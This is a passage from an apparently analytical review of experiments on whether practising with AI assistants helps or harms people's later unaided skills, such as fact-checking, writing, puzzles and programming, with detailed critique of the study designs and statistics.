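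The researchers also suspect that the restrained AI taught less experienced people a poor way of working, because its tracking software was designed to run without human help. They raise the possibility of deskilling but have limited evidence for it. Nobody took an unaided test at the start, and although the researchers balanced the groups for experience, they don't describe assigning people at random. The less experienced annotators in the restrained-AI group may have been slower from the start. Even with AI help in the first part, they were not significantly faster than their counterparts who worked by hand.

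The reported p-values also look too small, because the tests appear to count each video as a separate observation. The restrained-AI group had 14 less experienced annotators and the manual group had 11, so a few slow people could have affected many of the videos. If one person's times correlated at 0.3 across 12 videos, the true standard error would be about 2.1 times the one the tests assumed (√(1 + 11 × 0.3)). The p-value that Xu and colleagues report for the less experienced annotators, at most 0.0001, would then be at most about 0.06.

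Speed is an ambiguous measure here too. The annotators earned a fixed hourly wage, and in both parts of the study the more experienced ones were slower. Xu and colleagues think the experienced annotators knew what pace their employer would accept. An annotator who slows down after losing the AI may be less skilled, more careful, or in less of a hurry.

### A protocol for separating near from far transfer

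None of these three studies gave people a different kind of task or moved them to a different setting. Trattner, whose terms for tool removal and comparison groups appeared earlier, has proposed a protocol that would cover at least part of that range. It concerns people who use AI to check whether claims are true, and it has five phases:

1. **Baseline.** Everyone judges some claims without AI.
2. **Practice.** Chance assigns each person to one of four activities. In the first, an AI gives its verdict before the person has judged the claim. In another, the AI shows the evidence and asks for the person's judgement before it gives the same verdict. A third group practises without AI, and a fourth spends the time on something unrelated.
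3. **Immediate probe.** People in the two AI groups judge new claims, and chance decides whether they have the AI for each one.
4. **Delayed test.** After 7 to 14 days, for example, everyone judges new claims without AI.
5. **Debriefing.** The researchers give everyone reliable corrections and sources.

The probe measures how much the AI helps at that point, but it also exposes the AI users to more AI advice. Trattner therefore suggests randomly assigning some people in every group to skip the probe, so that their delayed scores show the effect of the practice alone.

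The delayed test includes claims at three distances from the practice claims. Near claims have the same subject and kind of evidence as the practice claims, intermediate claims have the same subject but need a different kind of evidence, and far claims need the same strategy in another subject. For example, someone who practised on claims about vitamins and medical trials might be tested on a claim about another vitamin, a health claim that depends on a doctored photograph, and a claim about a trial of a teaching method. Researchers should include several claims at each distance and check that none merely rewords a practice claim.

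What would count against transfer depends on the margin that researchers set in advance. If they treat differences under 5 percentage points as too small to matter, the possible results of comparing AI practice with the unrelated activity are as follows:

| Interval for the difference | Conclusion about AI practice |
|---|---|
| Entirely above +5 | It improved later unaided judgement |
| Entirely between −5 and +5 | It made no difference that matters |
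| Entirely below −5 | It left people worse off than doing something else |
| Crosses −5 or +5 | Unresolved |

Results in the second and third rows would both count against useful transfer. The same table works for the comparison with solo practice, but a result below −5 would then show only that AI practice was worse than solo practice. Transfer may also depend on how closely the test claims resemble the practice claims. If AI users did clearly better than people given the unrelated activity on near claims, but no differently on far ones, they would have learned about the subject without gaining a strategy they could use elsewhere.

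Trattner has not yet run the full protocol. A related study with some of the protocol's features randomly assigned 552 American adults to AI that gave its verdict first, AI that showed its evidence first, or practice with sources. Participants practiced on ten claims. After a median delay of eight days, 474 of them returned to judge 16 new health claims, with evidence cards but no AI verdict.

The odds of a correct answer were 0.79 times as high in the evidence-first group as in the verdict-first group (95% interval 0.62 to 1.00). If the verdict-first group got 70% right, the evidence-first group would have got about 65%. One might expect the opposite if judging first helps people learn. But the interval just includes no difference, and a separate test could not establish that the groups were within 5 points of each other. The study had no comparison group that did an unrelated activity,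 so it can't show whether either group learned anything.

A conclusive test would take many more people. Suppose two kinds of practice are equally good, people get about 70% of claims right, and each person judges six claims at a given distance. To have an 80% chance of showing that the difference is smaller than 5 percentage points, researchers would need about 240 people per group at the delayed test, and more if each person's answers are correlated. If 86% of people returned, as in the study above, researchers would need to recruit about 1,120 people across the four groups.

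Even a clear gain on new claims could come from greater caution, like the rise in F1 in the email example. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a sports drink helps people who rarely exercise, when the only trial studied trained athletes. Remembering the verdict on the drink doesn't help someone judge claims on other topics. Someone who has learned to ask whether the trial studied the right people can also judge a claim about a reading app for adults when the only trial involved children. But someone who has only become more sceptical will also refuse to accept the claim about the app, without noticing the problem.

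To test whether people learned specific rules for judging evidence or just became more cautious, Trattner proposes leaving one rule out of practice but including it in the test. People who learned the practised rules should improve only on claims that call for them, and should still accept claims with good evidence. In simulations, a moderate rise in caution instead lowered accuracy on well-supported claims by 9.8 points and raised it by 4.3 points on claims that people should reject or leave undecided, with nearly the same pattern for practised and unpractised rules. The simulations don't show which pattern real people would follow. They also assume that people can tell which rule a new claim calls for, although failing to recognise this is a common reason transfer fails.

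## Whether the effect lasts: delayed tests and repeated sessions

Most of the unaided tests described so far took place within minutes of practice. Testing so soon can make practice with AI seem more or less effective than it is.

An immediate test can overstate the lasting effect because the AI's remarks are still fresh. Someone whom a chatbot has just warned about lookalike bank addresses will probably catch the next one, but may not think of the warning a week later. The test can also understate the effect, since people who have just lost the chatbot may be temporarily tired or annoyed. The groups may also forget at different rates, as the readers in Roediger and Karpicke's experiment did.

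In the invented phishing experiment from the opening section, the chatbot users scored 66% just after practice and the people who had practised alone scored 72%. That result could continue in at least three ways:

| Why the chatbot users were behind | Chatbot users, a week later | Solo group, a week later |
|---|---|---|
| They were annoyed at losing the chatbot | 68% | 68% |
| They had learned less, and both groups forgot equally | 62% | 68% |
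| They had learned much less, but still remembered the chatbot's latest remarks | 57% | 68% |

In *WordCraft* (2026), people learned foreign words either from flashcards or with a tool that used a language model to help them build memory cues. Both groups remembered the meanings about equally well on an immediate test, but a week later those who had used the tool remembered significantly more.

Researchers often wait at least a day before the test so that participants have slept. In *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (2026), participants took a quiz 24 hours after reading about a topic. For each topic, two of the seven questions were about facts that nobody had seen, so the right answer was "I have not seen this information before". Such questions discourage guessing and looking up answers, which are harder to prevent once people have gone home.

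### Learning less or forgetting faster

Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, randomly assigned 120 business students to study artificial intelligence with ChatGPT or with traditional methods. On a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group scored 57.5% and the other group 68.5%. This test alone can't show whether the ChatGPT users forgot faster, as Barcaui had predicted, or were already 11 points behind when they finished studying. Judging from the reported statistics, only about 85 of the 120 students took the test, so the groups may no longer have been comparable.

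Researchers need at least two unaided tests to tell whether people learned less or forgot faster. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave two such tests to 55 computer science students who had written three short programs with either ChatGPT or a web search. The ChatGPT users' programs scored 89%, against 69% for the web search group. The ChatGPT users recalled less about the tasks immediately afterwards, scoring 41% against 53%. Two days later the scores were 39% and 52%. The gap only grew from 12 points to 13, so the ChatGPT users seem to have learned less at first and then forgotten at about the same rate as the web search group.

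Both quizzes used the same ten questions, however, and recalling an answer strengthens the memory of it, so the first quiz may have slowed forgetting in both groups. Researchers could check this by giving the first quiz to only half of each group. Some questions were also about details of the programs students had submitted. Someone who pasted in ChatGPT's code would struggle with those, but might be no worse at writing a new program.

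To show whether learning lasts, both the first test and the delayed test have to be unaided. In *Short-Term Gains, Long-Term Gaps* (2025), people who used ChatGPT or Google initially outperformed people who used an electronic textbook, but their advantage on simpler material was gone three weeks later. If they led at first only because they had the tools during the test, the lead would have disappeared without the tools even if nobody had forgotten anything.

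### A week after studying with ChatGPT

Contractor and Reyes's *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, cited earlier for finding a positive effect on test scores, describes a trial with a second session a week later. In spring 2025, 211 students at Middlebury College had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on that topic. They had answered only 30% of the pretest questions correctly.

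The students worked in paired computer labs, and the researchers randomly chose which lab in each pair could use AI. Students in that lab had a ChatGPT account open on their screens, while those in the other could search the web but not use AI. Two proctors watched each lab. Everyone then answered five new questions without help. About a week later, they answered ten more questions and wrote another essay on the same topic, again without help. The researchers hadn't told them to expect more tests, and no student reported studying in between. Students earned $5 for attending only the first session and $50 for attending both, and 205 of the 211 came back.

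Contractor and Reyes published their results in July 2026 and revised them in October:

| Effect of access to AI | July version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Test on the same day | +0.27 SD | +0.28 SD |
| Test a week later | +0.27 SD | +0.21 SD (p = 0.068) |
| Essay written while AI was available | +0.17 SD (not significant) | +0.34 SD |
| Unaided essay a week later | +0.20 SD (not significant) | +0.24 SD (p = 0.083) |

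The two versions report different essay results from the same experiment. In the July version, essays barely improved while students had AI, then improved in style and relevance a week later when they wrote alone. In the October version, the essays were already better in the first session, and the clearest gains a week later were in style and the use of evidence. The October analysis leaves out 23 graders who had failed a comprehension check, which may explain part of the change. Graders rated five aspects of each essay, so one or two could easily look significant by chance. Only the improvement in style appears in both versions, and I would not rely much on the other results.

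The test result held up better but is still uncertain. In the October version, students who had been allowed to use AI scored about 54% a week later, compared with 50% for the others. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.2 to +8 percentage points. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.21 standard deviations takes about 360 people per group by the formula given earlier, or somewhat fewer with good pretest information. This trial had about 100 per group.

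The AI group's lead shrank from 7.2 points to 3.9, but this doesn't show that the group forgot faster. The control group gained 25.7 points during the first session and was still 19.4 points above its pretest score a week later, so it kept about three quarters of its gain. If the AI group had kept the same share of its extra gain, its lead would have been 5.4 points, which is well within the interval. The comparison is rough because each test used different questions.

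The delayed effect is smaller and less certain, but it is probably the better measure of what students learned, because nobody broke the test rules in the second session. On the first day, students in the AI group broke the rules more often than other students, for example by looking things up. When Contractor and Reyes left out everyone who admitted to this, the same-day effect fell from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations.

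Contractor and Reyes suggest two reasons for the gains. Students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching, and they enjoyed the task about 11% more. But reading and searching rose by only 4.4% of total learning time, or about a minute and a half. Even if the control group had gained all its 25.7 points from its 15 minutes of reading and searching, another minute and a half at that rate would add only about 2.6 points, not the full 7.2-point gain. If the whole gain is real, students must also have learned more per minute. The researchers' model likewise assumes that AI explanations make reading more productive, but that handing the essay over to AI removes a reason to learn the material.

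Their evidence on students who handed the essay over to the AI is very limited. A research assistant classified 9% of the AI users, about six people, as having the AI do the work for them. These students' first essays were rated 1.5 standard deviations above the control group's, and their unaided essays slightly below. In July, a language model had classified 32% of AI users this way.

### Cover letters and the case for good examples

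Students who had been denied AI guessed that it would have raised their score on the later test by 25.5 points, more than six times the actual effect. But when Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Learning not cheating*, described an experiment on writing practice to 150 people, 65% wrongly expected practice alone to teach more than practice with AI.

The experiment had 2,238 participants. Everyone rewrote a bad cover letter unaided and then had a short lesson on five principles of clear writing, such as keeping text short and making it easy to navigate. One group rewrote a second letter with an AI tool that instantly applied these principles, another rewrote it alone, and a third group did not practice. Everyone then rewrote a new letter without AI, and the researchers invited them to rewrite another the next day. The best writers earned a bonus.

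People who had practised with AI wrote better letters than people who had practised alone, by 0.38 standard deviations on the same day and 0.41 on the next. The AI users had typed only about a quarter as much during practice and said that it took less effort, so they might have done better on the same day because they were less tired. Tiredness is unlikely to explain the difference a day later.

But practising alone was a weak comparison, because the next day people who had practised alone did no better than people who had not practised at all (d = 0.05, p = 0.331). The solo group had spent about four minutes rewriting a letter, without feedback and without seeing a good version of it, whereas the AI users did see one. The experiment therefore varied the amount of instruction as well as the use of AI, and a solo group given a good letter to study afterwards might have caught up.

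Lira and colleagues similarly conclude that the AI taught by example. They tested this in another experiment with 2,003 people, in which one group only read an AI-written letter, without being able to edit it. On the same-day test, this group beat people who had practised alone by 0.37 standard deviations and did about as well as those who had practised with the AI (a difference of 0.03). If the groups were roughly equal in size, the 95% interval around that difference would extend only about 0.11 either way, so working with the tool can't have helped much more than reading its output. The benefits of both were still there a day later.

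This is good evidence that an example was enough, but it doesn't show that the example had to come from AI, because no group read a good letter written by a person. Lira and colleagues emphasise that AI can tailor examples to each learner, but everyone in the experiment started from the same prepared text, so the experiment provides little evidence about tailoring.

It is also unclear whether employers would find the AI users' letters much better, although the AI users certainly picked up the recommended style. GPT-4o scored the letters on the lesson's five principles, which the AI tool also applied, and its scores agreed well with those of trained people on a sample of 30 letters. But when other people chose which of two letters would be more likely to win an interview, they picked letters from the AI group 54% of the time and letters from the solo group 50% of the time.

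Lira and colleagues report in the text that 87% of participants in the main experiment responded the next day, with similar rates in every group, but the averages they plot for that day come from 1,294 people, or 58%. That difference needs an explanation. In the experiment with the example-only group, the next-day averages come from 608 of 2,003 people, or 30%. Similar dropout rates reduce the risk of bias but don't rule it out, because the people who left one group may have differed from those who left another. The main effect hardly changed from one day to the next, which makes a large bias less likely.

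### A month of judging the news

A single delayed test shows what remains after one session. But people who use AI tend to use it repeatedly, so researchers also need to know how unaided performance changes over several sessions. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) had people judge whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake in three sessions: at the start, after two weeks and after four weeks.

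In each session, people first judged four items alone. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, which argued for the right answer, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items alone. The chatbot raised accuracy by 21 percentage points on average while people were using it.

In the first part of each session, participants work on new items without AI, which gives a learning curve with three points, one per session. The first point is a baseline because it comes before any AI help in the study. The later points come about two weeks after participants last talked with the chatbot.

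Accuracy on this measure was 3.4 points above the baseline in week 2 and 6.8 points below it in week 4. Neither change was significant. The 95% interval for week 4 (−15.3 to +1.7) is too wide to establish a decline, but it makes a large improvement unlikely, even though by then people had discussed eight items with the chatbot and judged about 18 without it.

The study's main result is that accuracy in the last part of the session was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than at the start of the study (p < 0.001). Rani and colleagues conclude that AI may erode people's ability to spot misinformation, but they note that accuracy fell less at the start of sessions than at the end. They suggest that some of the fall came from tiredness or brief dependence on the chatbot, and that people partly recovered between sessions. If so, testing people only straight after the chatbot conversations would have greatly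 overstated the lasting harm.

Even the smaller decline may have nothing to do with AI, because no group judged the news without it. Each of the three sessions used a different subset of the study's 49 items, so the items in week 4 may have been harder. Accuracy at the end of sessions fell only for fake items, which a few unusually convincing fakes in week 4 could explain. People may also have grown bored by the third session.

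If a no-AI group's scores had risen by 5 points through practice, the AI would have left people about 12 points worse off at the start of week 4. If that group's scores had fallen by 12 points, the AI would have left them about 5 points better off.

Dropouts and exclusions add to the uncertainty. Of the 105 people recruited, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded 10 for failing attention checks, which left 67. The analysis compares each of the 67 with themselves, so the decline can't come from better participants leaving. But the other 38 might have changed differently. If their accuracy had risen by an average of 12 points, the average change for all 105 would have been zero. A rise that large is conceivable when people judge four items at a time.

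Participants' impressions are a poor guide to whether they improved. By the last session, 18 of the 67 had gone from doubting the AI to crediting it with teaching them, but participants as a group were no better at judging news without it than when they started.

### A prediction for months later

Over longer periods, what people do between practice and the test also matters. In *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, Akgun and Toker (2026) had all their students try problems with AI before being taught, then randomly assigned them to different kinds of later practice. How much the students retained over seven weeks depended on how that practice was structured. Since everyone started with the AI, the study can't show whether doing so helped.

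Trattner's *Verification Learning Theory*, introduced in the previous section, predicts what people will be able to judge alone months after practising with AI. It is a mathematical model with simulations, and Trattner collected no data to test it. It covers practice in which people judge claims against evidence and then read a correct explanation that doesn't come from the AI.

According to the theory, people learn mainly from checks, which are attempts to apply the relevant rule before reading the explanation. For example, a person might ask whether a trial studied the kind of people the claim is about. A failed attempt still counts as a check, but copying a correct verdict doesn't. Reading the explanation without first making a check teaches only a little.

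People check less when they trust the AI more. The theory represents their trust as

trust = (κ × stated reliability + number of verdicts seen to be right) ÷ (κ + number of verdicts seen)

where κ is how many verdicts' worth of experience people treat the stated reliability as equal to. Suppose people hear that an AI is right 80% of the time, and κ is 10. Their trust starts at 0.80. If the AI then gets 24 verdicts in a row right, it rises to (8 + 24) ÷ 34, or 0.94, and they check less and less. If the AI really does make mistakes at the stated rate, trust stays near 0.80 and they keep checking.

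Some tasks make checking unavoidable. For example, a researcher can ask people which alteration to the evidence would change whether it supports a claim. The AI's verdict on the original evidence doesn't answer that question, so people have to think about the rule themselves.

Trattner simulated tests 90 days after practice with 1,000 sets of assumed values for forgetting, trust and the other quantities in the model. The gains below are medians, in percentage points of accuracy, with the range that covers the middle 80% of the simulations:

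| Practice condition | Compared with | Claims checked | Predicted gain after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-right AI, task requires a check | Always-right AI, verdict can be copied | 100% v 16% | 5.8 (1.3 to 13.9) |
| AI that errs as often as stated, verdict can be copied | Always-right AI, verdict can be copied | 57% v 16% | 3.6 (0.9 to 10.4) |
| AI said to err that never does, verdict can be copied | Always-right AI, verdict can be copied | 40% v 16% | 2.4 (0.6 to 7.7) |
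| AI said to err that never does, task requires a check | Always-right AI, task requires a check | 100% v 100% | 0 |

So the theory predicts that people can learn more from a less reliable AI, but only where they could otherwise copy its answers. The direction of each gain follows from the assumptions, but its size depends on values nobody has measured. In the simulations, the gains were larger after 90 days than after a week, then changed little up to a year. If the simulations are right, even a one-week test would understate the benefit of checking.

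The zero in the last row is the most revealing prediction to test. Doubt about the AI might also make people check more thoroughly or read the explanation more closely. If so, people who had heard that the AI makes mistakes would do better even when everyone had to check. Trattner calculates that a study would need about 530 people per group to show that any such difference is smaller than 2 percentage points, and about 2,100 per group to show that it is smaller than 1 point.

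The cover-letter experiments are hard to reconcile with the idea that people learn little unless they try a task themselves. People who only read a good letter learned as much as people who practised with the AI, and more than people who worked alone. Writing in a recommended style is a different skill from judging evidence, and Trattner acknowledges that beginners learn well from worked examples. Still, if reading a correct explanation teaches nearly as much as making a check, the predicted gains almost disappear.

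All four comparisons are also between people who practise with an AI. Trattner suggests adding a group that gets the same claims, evidence and explanations but no AI verdicts, to test whether practising with an AI is better than practising without one.

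## How much people use the AI, and how

In most of the experiments described so far, people given an AI could decide whether to use it, how often, and what to ask for. That makes it hard to interpret the low unaided scores of heavy users, such as the people who mainly asked for answers in the fractions experiments by Liu and colleagues, or the developers who handed most of their work to the AI. People who find a task hard have the most reason to ask for help, and they would probably score low on an unaided test anyway.

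The opposite bias is also possible. Riedl and Bogert's *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity* used data on 52,000 people from an online chess platform and found that stronger players sought AI feedback more often. Heavy users could therefore perform better even if the feedback taught them nothing.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* separates the condition researchers assign from the parts of the task a person ends up doing. Some of the experiments it reviews randomised the kind of help people got, but none randomised how much of the thinking people did themselves.

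### The effect of access and the effect of use

Suppose 60 of every 100 people are beginners, who score 60% on an unaided phishing test after practising alone. The other 40 are experienced and score 80%. When a chatbot is available during practice, all the beginners use it and none of the experienced people do.

| | Chatbot users | People who ignore it | Everyone with access | Everyone without access |
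|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the chatbot has no effect | 60% | 80% | 68% | 68% |
| Using the chatbot costs 5 points | 55% | 80% | 65% | 68% |

In the top row, the chatbot has no effect on users, yet they score 20 points below the people who ignored it and 8 points below the group without access. Only the difference between the last two columns gives the correct answer of zero. This difference is the effect of access, also called the intention-to-treat effect.

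In the bottom row, the effect of access is only −3 points because 40% of the people with access never used the chatbot. If access matters only through use, the whole loss must come from the 60% who used it, so the effect of use is −3 ÷ 0.6 = −5 points. Statisticians call random access an instrument here because it changes whether people use the AI but has no other connection with their scores.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment with customer service workers at Alibaba, applies a version of this method. Workers with higher customer ratings may have been less inclined to use the assistant, which would bias a direct comparison of users and non-users. The paper also discusses the method's main assumption, that access has no effect except through use. In a learning experiment, people with access to a chatbot might try less hard because help is available, even if they never use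 it. Dividing by 0.6 would then attribute the whole loss to those who used the chatbot, although everyone with access shared it.

In the larger fractions experiment, 37 of the 308 people given access to the AI said they hadn't used it. Access lowered scores by 6 points on average. If it affected only the people who used the AI, it lowered their scores by about 7 points.

### Matching users with similar non-users

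Researchers can also compare users with non-users who started out equally good. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, in May 2026, with 132 people who worked out the order of six objects from a set of clues. People solved puzzles alone for about 8 minutes, then with or without help for 20 minutes, then alone again. The "AI" was a simple program that always gave correct positions. People could ask it once per puzzle, which reduced their reward for solving that puzzle from 1 point to 0.8.

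The researchers called people light users if they asked for help on up to 40% of the puzzles, and heavy users if they asked on more. They used each person's speed and accuracy at the start to estimate how likely that person was to be a user (a propensity score). They then paired each user with the non-user whose score was closest.

On the final unaided puzzles, the 24 heavy users placed an average of 4.15 of the 6 objects correctly, compared with 4.99 for their matches. The heavy users also took longer per puzzle (116 seconds compared with 78). Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.01). The 36 light users placed an average of 4.95 objects correctly, compared with 4.61 for their matches (p = 0.08), and took about as long as their matches did.

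The large gap for heavy users fits the idea that they learned less, but matching may not have made the comparison fair, because a few puzzles measure skill imprecisely. Suppose that before getting any help, heavy users could place 4.0 objects on average and non-users 4.6, and that 60% of the variation in pretest scores reflects skill and the rest luck. If a heavy user and a non-user both scored 4.3, the heavy user was probably a bit lucky and the non-user a bit unlucky. The best guesses for their real skill are 4.18 and 4.42, so matching has removed only 60% of the original difference.

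The pool of non-users is another problem. Only 42 people had no access to help, but if the researchers matched every user, the pool must have contained 72 people, including 30 who could have asked for help and never did. People who turn down help may be unusually keen or able, as those in the fractions experiment probably were. The researchers could have avoided this problem by drawing matches only from the 42 people without access.

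The two groups' matches also differed, by chance or for reasons the pretest missed. The light users' matches scored 4.61, and the heavy users' matches scored 4.99. If both had scored 4.61, the heavy users' deficit would have been 0.46 objects instead of 0.84.

In the same experiment, whether each request revealed one object or three was random, so comparing the two doesn't depend on matching. People who could reveal three objects solved puzzles faster and more accurately while they had help (p < 0.10), and afterwards did about as well as people who never had it. People who could reveal only one got no clear benefit at the time and did somewhat worse afterwards (p = 0.08). Wu and colleagues suggest that a weak hint interrupts people's reasoning without making the puzzle much easier. They note that people with one-object help were less accurate on the puzzles where they asked for it. But people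 presumably ask for help on the puzzles they find hardest, which could also explain the lower accuracy.

They also conclude that three-object help widens the gap between stronger and weaker people. At the end, people who had started in the top half placed 2.56 more correct objects per minute than those who had started in the bottom half, compared with 1.46 in the group without AI. The p-value for the gap without AI (0.06) implies a standard error of about 0.8 for that gap alone, so the difference of 1.10 between the two gaps could easily be chance.

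### Making help cheaper or more expensive

A later experiment by Wu and colleagues, described earlier, with 124 people, randomised whether AI help was unavailable or available at a deduction of 0.1 or 0.18 points per request. Each request revealed one object, and people could make as many requests as they liked.

Randomly assigning the price of help gives stronger evidence than matching, because matching can balance only what the researchers measured. Random assignment should also balance patience, motivation and everything else that might make someone both ask for help and learn less. If people offered a lower price ask for help more often and later do worse, existing differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the result.

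| | No AI | Costly AI | Cheap AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | n/a | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| Gain from first to last phase, in correct objects per minute | 1.95 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Seconds per puzzle in the last phase | 92 | 87 | 112 |

The gains are in the order we would expect if help displaced learning, but the evidence is weak. The researchers report p < 0.10 for the difference between cheap AI and no AI, using a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in only one direction. The usual two-sided p-value would be about 0.20, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1.6 to +0.3 objects per minute. Even the difference in requests is uncertain, with a two-sided p-value of about 0.14. Dividing the difference in gains between the two prices by the difference in requests suggests a loss of 0.1 objects per minute for each request, but this estimate is very unreliable because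 both numbers are so uncertain.

The times are more convincing. As mentioned earlier, people offered cheap help worked more slowly than both other groups, and the difference is statistically clear. People offered costly help were as fast as those who never had any. This fits poorly with the theory that weak hints are especially disruptive, because the costly help closely resembled the one-object help in the May experiment and had nearly the same price.

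Even when the price of help is set at random, it may affect learning directly as well as through the number of requests. Someone who sees that help is expensive may concentrate harder on every puzzle, including those on which they would never have asked for help.

### A model of hidden skill

Wu and colleagues also used a Bayesian model to estimate how much each person's skill had changed. Nobody can observe skill directly, so the model treats accuracy and speed as two imperfect signs of it:

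accuracy = average accuracy + skill + noise

log of response time = average − skill + noise

final skill = initial skill + change

change = a + b × initial skill + s × solo share + noise

Solo share is the fraction of time on each puzzle that someone spent working before asking for help, averaged over the 20-minute phase. It is 100% for someone who never asked. s measures how strongly solo share is associated with improvement among people who started out equally skilled.

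A Bayesian analysis starts with a wide range of plausible values for each unknown and gives more weight to the values that fit the data. It addresses one weakness of matching by treating a high pretest score as partly skill and partly luck.

The estimate of s was 0.125 standard deviations of skill for each standard deviation of solo share, with a 95% credible interval from 0.002 to 0.246. According to the researchers, one extra minute of solo work during the 20 minutes was associated with 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% shorter times at the end. When they replaced solo share with the number of requests, the estimate was almost exactly zero (−0.122 to 0.124). They concluded that how much people think for themselves matters more than how often they ask the AI.

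The data don't fully support that conclusion. The two intervals overlap for about half their length, and when the researchers added the price of help to the model, the interval for solo share included zero (−0.017 to 0.245). The solo-share model predicted the results of people left out of the fitting slightly better, but the researchers call the differences modest. The number of requests is also a poor measure here. The reported test implies a standard deviation of about 10 requests around an average of 5, so a few people who asked for help very often could dominate the estimate.

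Learning might also raise people's solo share, rather than the other way around. Someone who works out a good strategy five minutes into the phase will need less help for the remaining fifteen. The model adjusts for how skilled people were at the start, but not for how quickly they were improving. The researchers describe the result as an association.

### Adjusting for progress during practice

Solo share is determined after people get access to the AI, so adjusting for it can bias a result even when access was assigned at random.

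*AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024) reports two laboratory experiments with 107 and 69 university students, mostly beginners. The students spent 45 minutes on an introduction to Python programming with 24 parts, each containing an explanation and an exercise. The researchers randomly chose which students could use the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. All students took an unaided 20-question test before and after the lesson. Those with ChatGPT improved by 5.4 questions in one experiment and 5.0 in the other, compared with 4.8 and 4.2 for the control groups. Neither difference was statistically significant.

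In the experiment with 107 students, the laboratory's software blocked copying and pasting, which the researchers hadn't intended. They allowed it in the other experiment three weeks later. Students with ChatGPT then asked for about three more solutions each than in the earlier experiment, but didn't ask for more explanations. They sent 42% of their requests for solutions before attempting the exercise.

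The researchers wanted to know whether easy copying had changed how many topics students covered or how well they understood each one. They compared the ChatGPT users in the two experiments, adjusting for background and pretest scores:

- Students who could copy and paste completed 1.73 more exercises.
- Each completed exercise went with 0.67 more correct answers on the final test, so the extra exercises should have added 1.73 × 0.67 = 1.16 answers.
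- They actually got 0.25 fewer answers right.
- The missing 1.41 answers (1.16 + 0.25) therefore represent poorer understanding of each topic.

The trouble lies in the last step. Completing an exercise means something different when a student can paste in the answer. Here is an invented case in which the AI has no effect on what anyone learns:

| | Exercises completed alone | Exercises completed with AI | Final test, either way |
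|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger students | 20 | 20 | 12 correct |
| Weaker students | 12 | 20 | 6 correct |

If each group is half strong and half weak, both groups average 9 on the final test, so the AI's true effect is zero. If we then adjust for progress by comparing only students who completed 20 exercises, the students without AI are all strong and average 12. The students with AI include weaker ones who reached 20 by copying, and they average 9. The AI therefore appears to lower scores by 3 answers. The exclusion rule in the smaller fractions experiment had the same problem, because people could avoid being excluded by copying.

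Students who paste in solutions without trying the exercise quite possibly understand less, but an adjusted difference of −1.41 would be unsurprising even if their understanding hadn't changed. The unadjusted difference of −0.25 avoids the bias from adjustment, but its 95% interval runs from about −1.7 to +1.2. It also compares students from sessions three weeks apart rather than randomly assigned groups.

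Adjusting for exercises completed also matters for the paper's broader claim that language models harm students with less prior knowledge. Without the adjustment, access to ChatGPT raised the final score by only 0.04 questions among students in the bottom half on the pretest, and by about 2.6 questions among those in the top half. The harm to the bottom half (−0.95) appears only after the adjustment. So the exploratory evidence suggests that ChatGPT may have helped the stronger students more, but it doesn't show that it harmed the weaker ones.

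Researchers could separate how much material people cover from how well they understand it by choosing a set of topics in advance, giving everyone enough time to cover them, and testing only those topics. They could also report exercises completed and test scores separately.

Lehmann and colleagues used another method to address self-selected use in a field study of 113 students on two programming courses. They estimated use from how closely each homework answer resembled code written by ChatGPT, and used ChatGPT's service outages as an instrument because outages reduce use for reasons unrelated to a student's ability. In this analysis, each earlier answer identical to ChatGPT's lowered the grade on later questions by 6 percentage points.

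The idea is clever, but students could use ChatGPT on the later questions too, so the grades don't measure unaided performance. The size of the effect is also hard to believe. Taken literally, it means that a student who copied ten answers would lose 60 points, in courses where the average homework grade was 95%.

### Limiting access at random

Experiments can also randomly assign how freely people may use an AI. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* reports an experiment in which more than 200 chess club members trained for three months. Everyone got automatic tips. These showed an optimal move at critical positions, according to *Research platform overview*. In one of the two conditions, players could also ask for the best move whenever they liked.

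Players who could ask for the best move improved by 30%, compared with 64% for players who couldn't. The difference persisted in tests some weeks after training. Players who had the option used it sparingly at first, but by the end they were asking every three or four moves, although some said in interviews that they knew it was bad for them. Because chance decided who could ask, weaker players choosing more help can't explain the gap. But both groups got tips, so the experiment doesn't show whether either learned more than it would have by practising alone.

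Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, expected students to learn more if their access to an AI tutor was delayed, but found no evidence that the delay helped. They gave 334 university students 25 minutes to study part of an economics textbook. Some had only the text, some had an AI tutor throughout, and some got the tutor after 10 minutes of reading. On a paid, unaided test, students with the tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations above those with only the text. Students who had to wait scored 0.13 standard deviations above the text-only group, which was not a significant difference. The difference between the two tutor groups was also uncertain (p = 0.066).

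Students who had the tutor from the start still read for nearly six minutes on average before asking it anything. Those who had to wait sent more messages per minute once they could use it. Fischer and colleagues suggest that the delay let questions pile up and disrupted studying, which is plausible, though message counts can't confirm it. The kind of help may also explain why the results differ from those in chess. A student still has to understand the tutor's explanation of a textbook passage, while a player who asks for the best move no longer has to find it.

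### Thinking aloud and asking for the next move

People with the same access to an AI can use it very differently. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, an October 2026 paper, examines the messages 139 people sent an AI assistant while playing Connect Four and 111 others sent while playing the board game Othello. The assistant ran on GPT-5.5, and the researchers gave it the best next move in advance. Players then played similar positions without the assistant. A panel of language models sorted the players' messages into types, such as thinking aloud ("I'm thinking 5, it sets up nicely") and requests for a solution ("What should I do now?").

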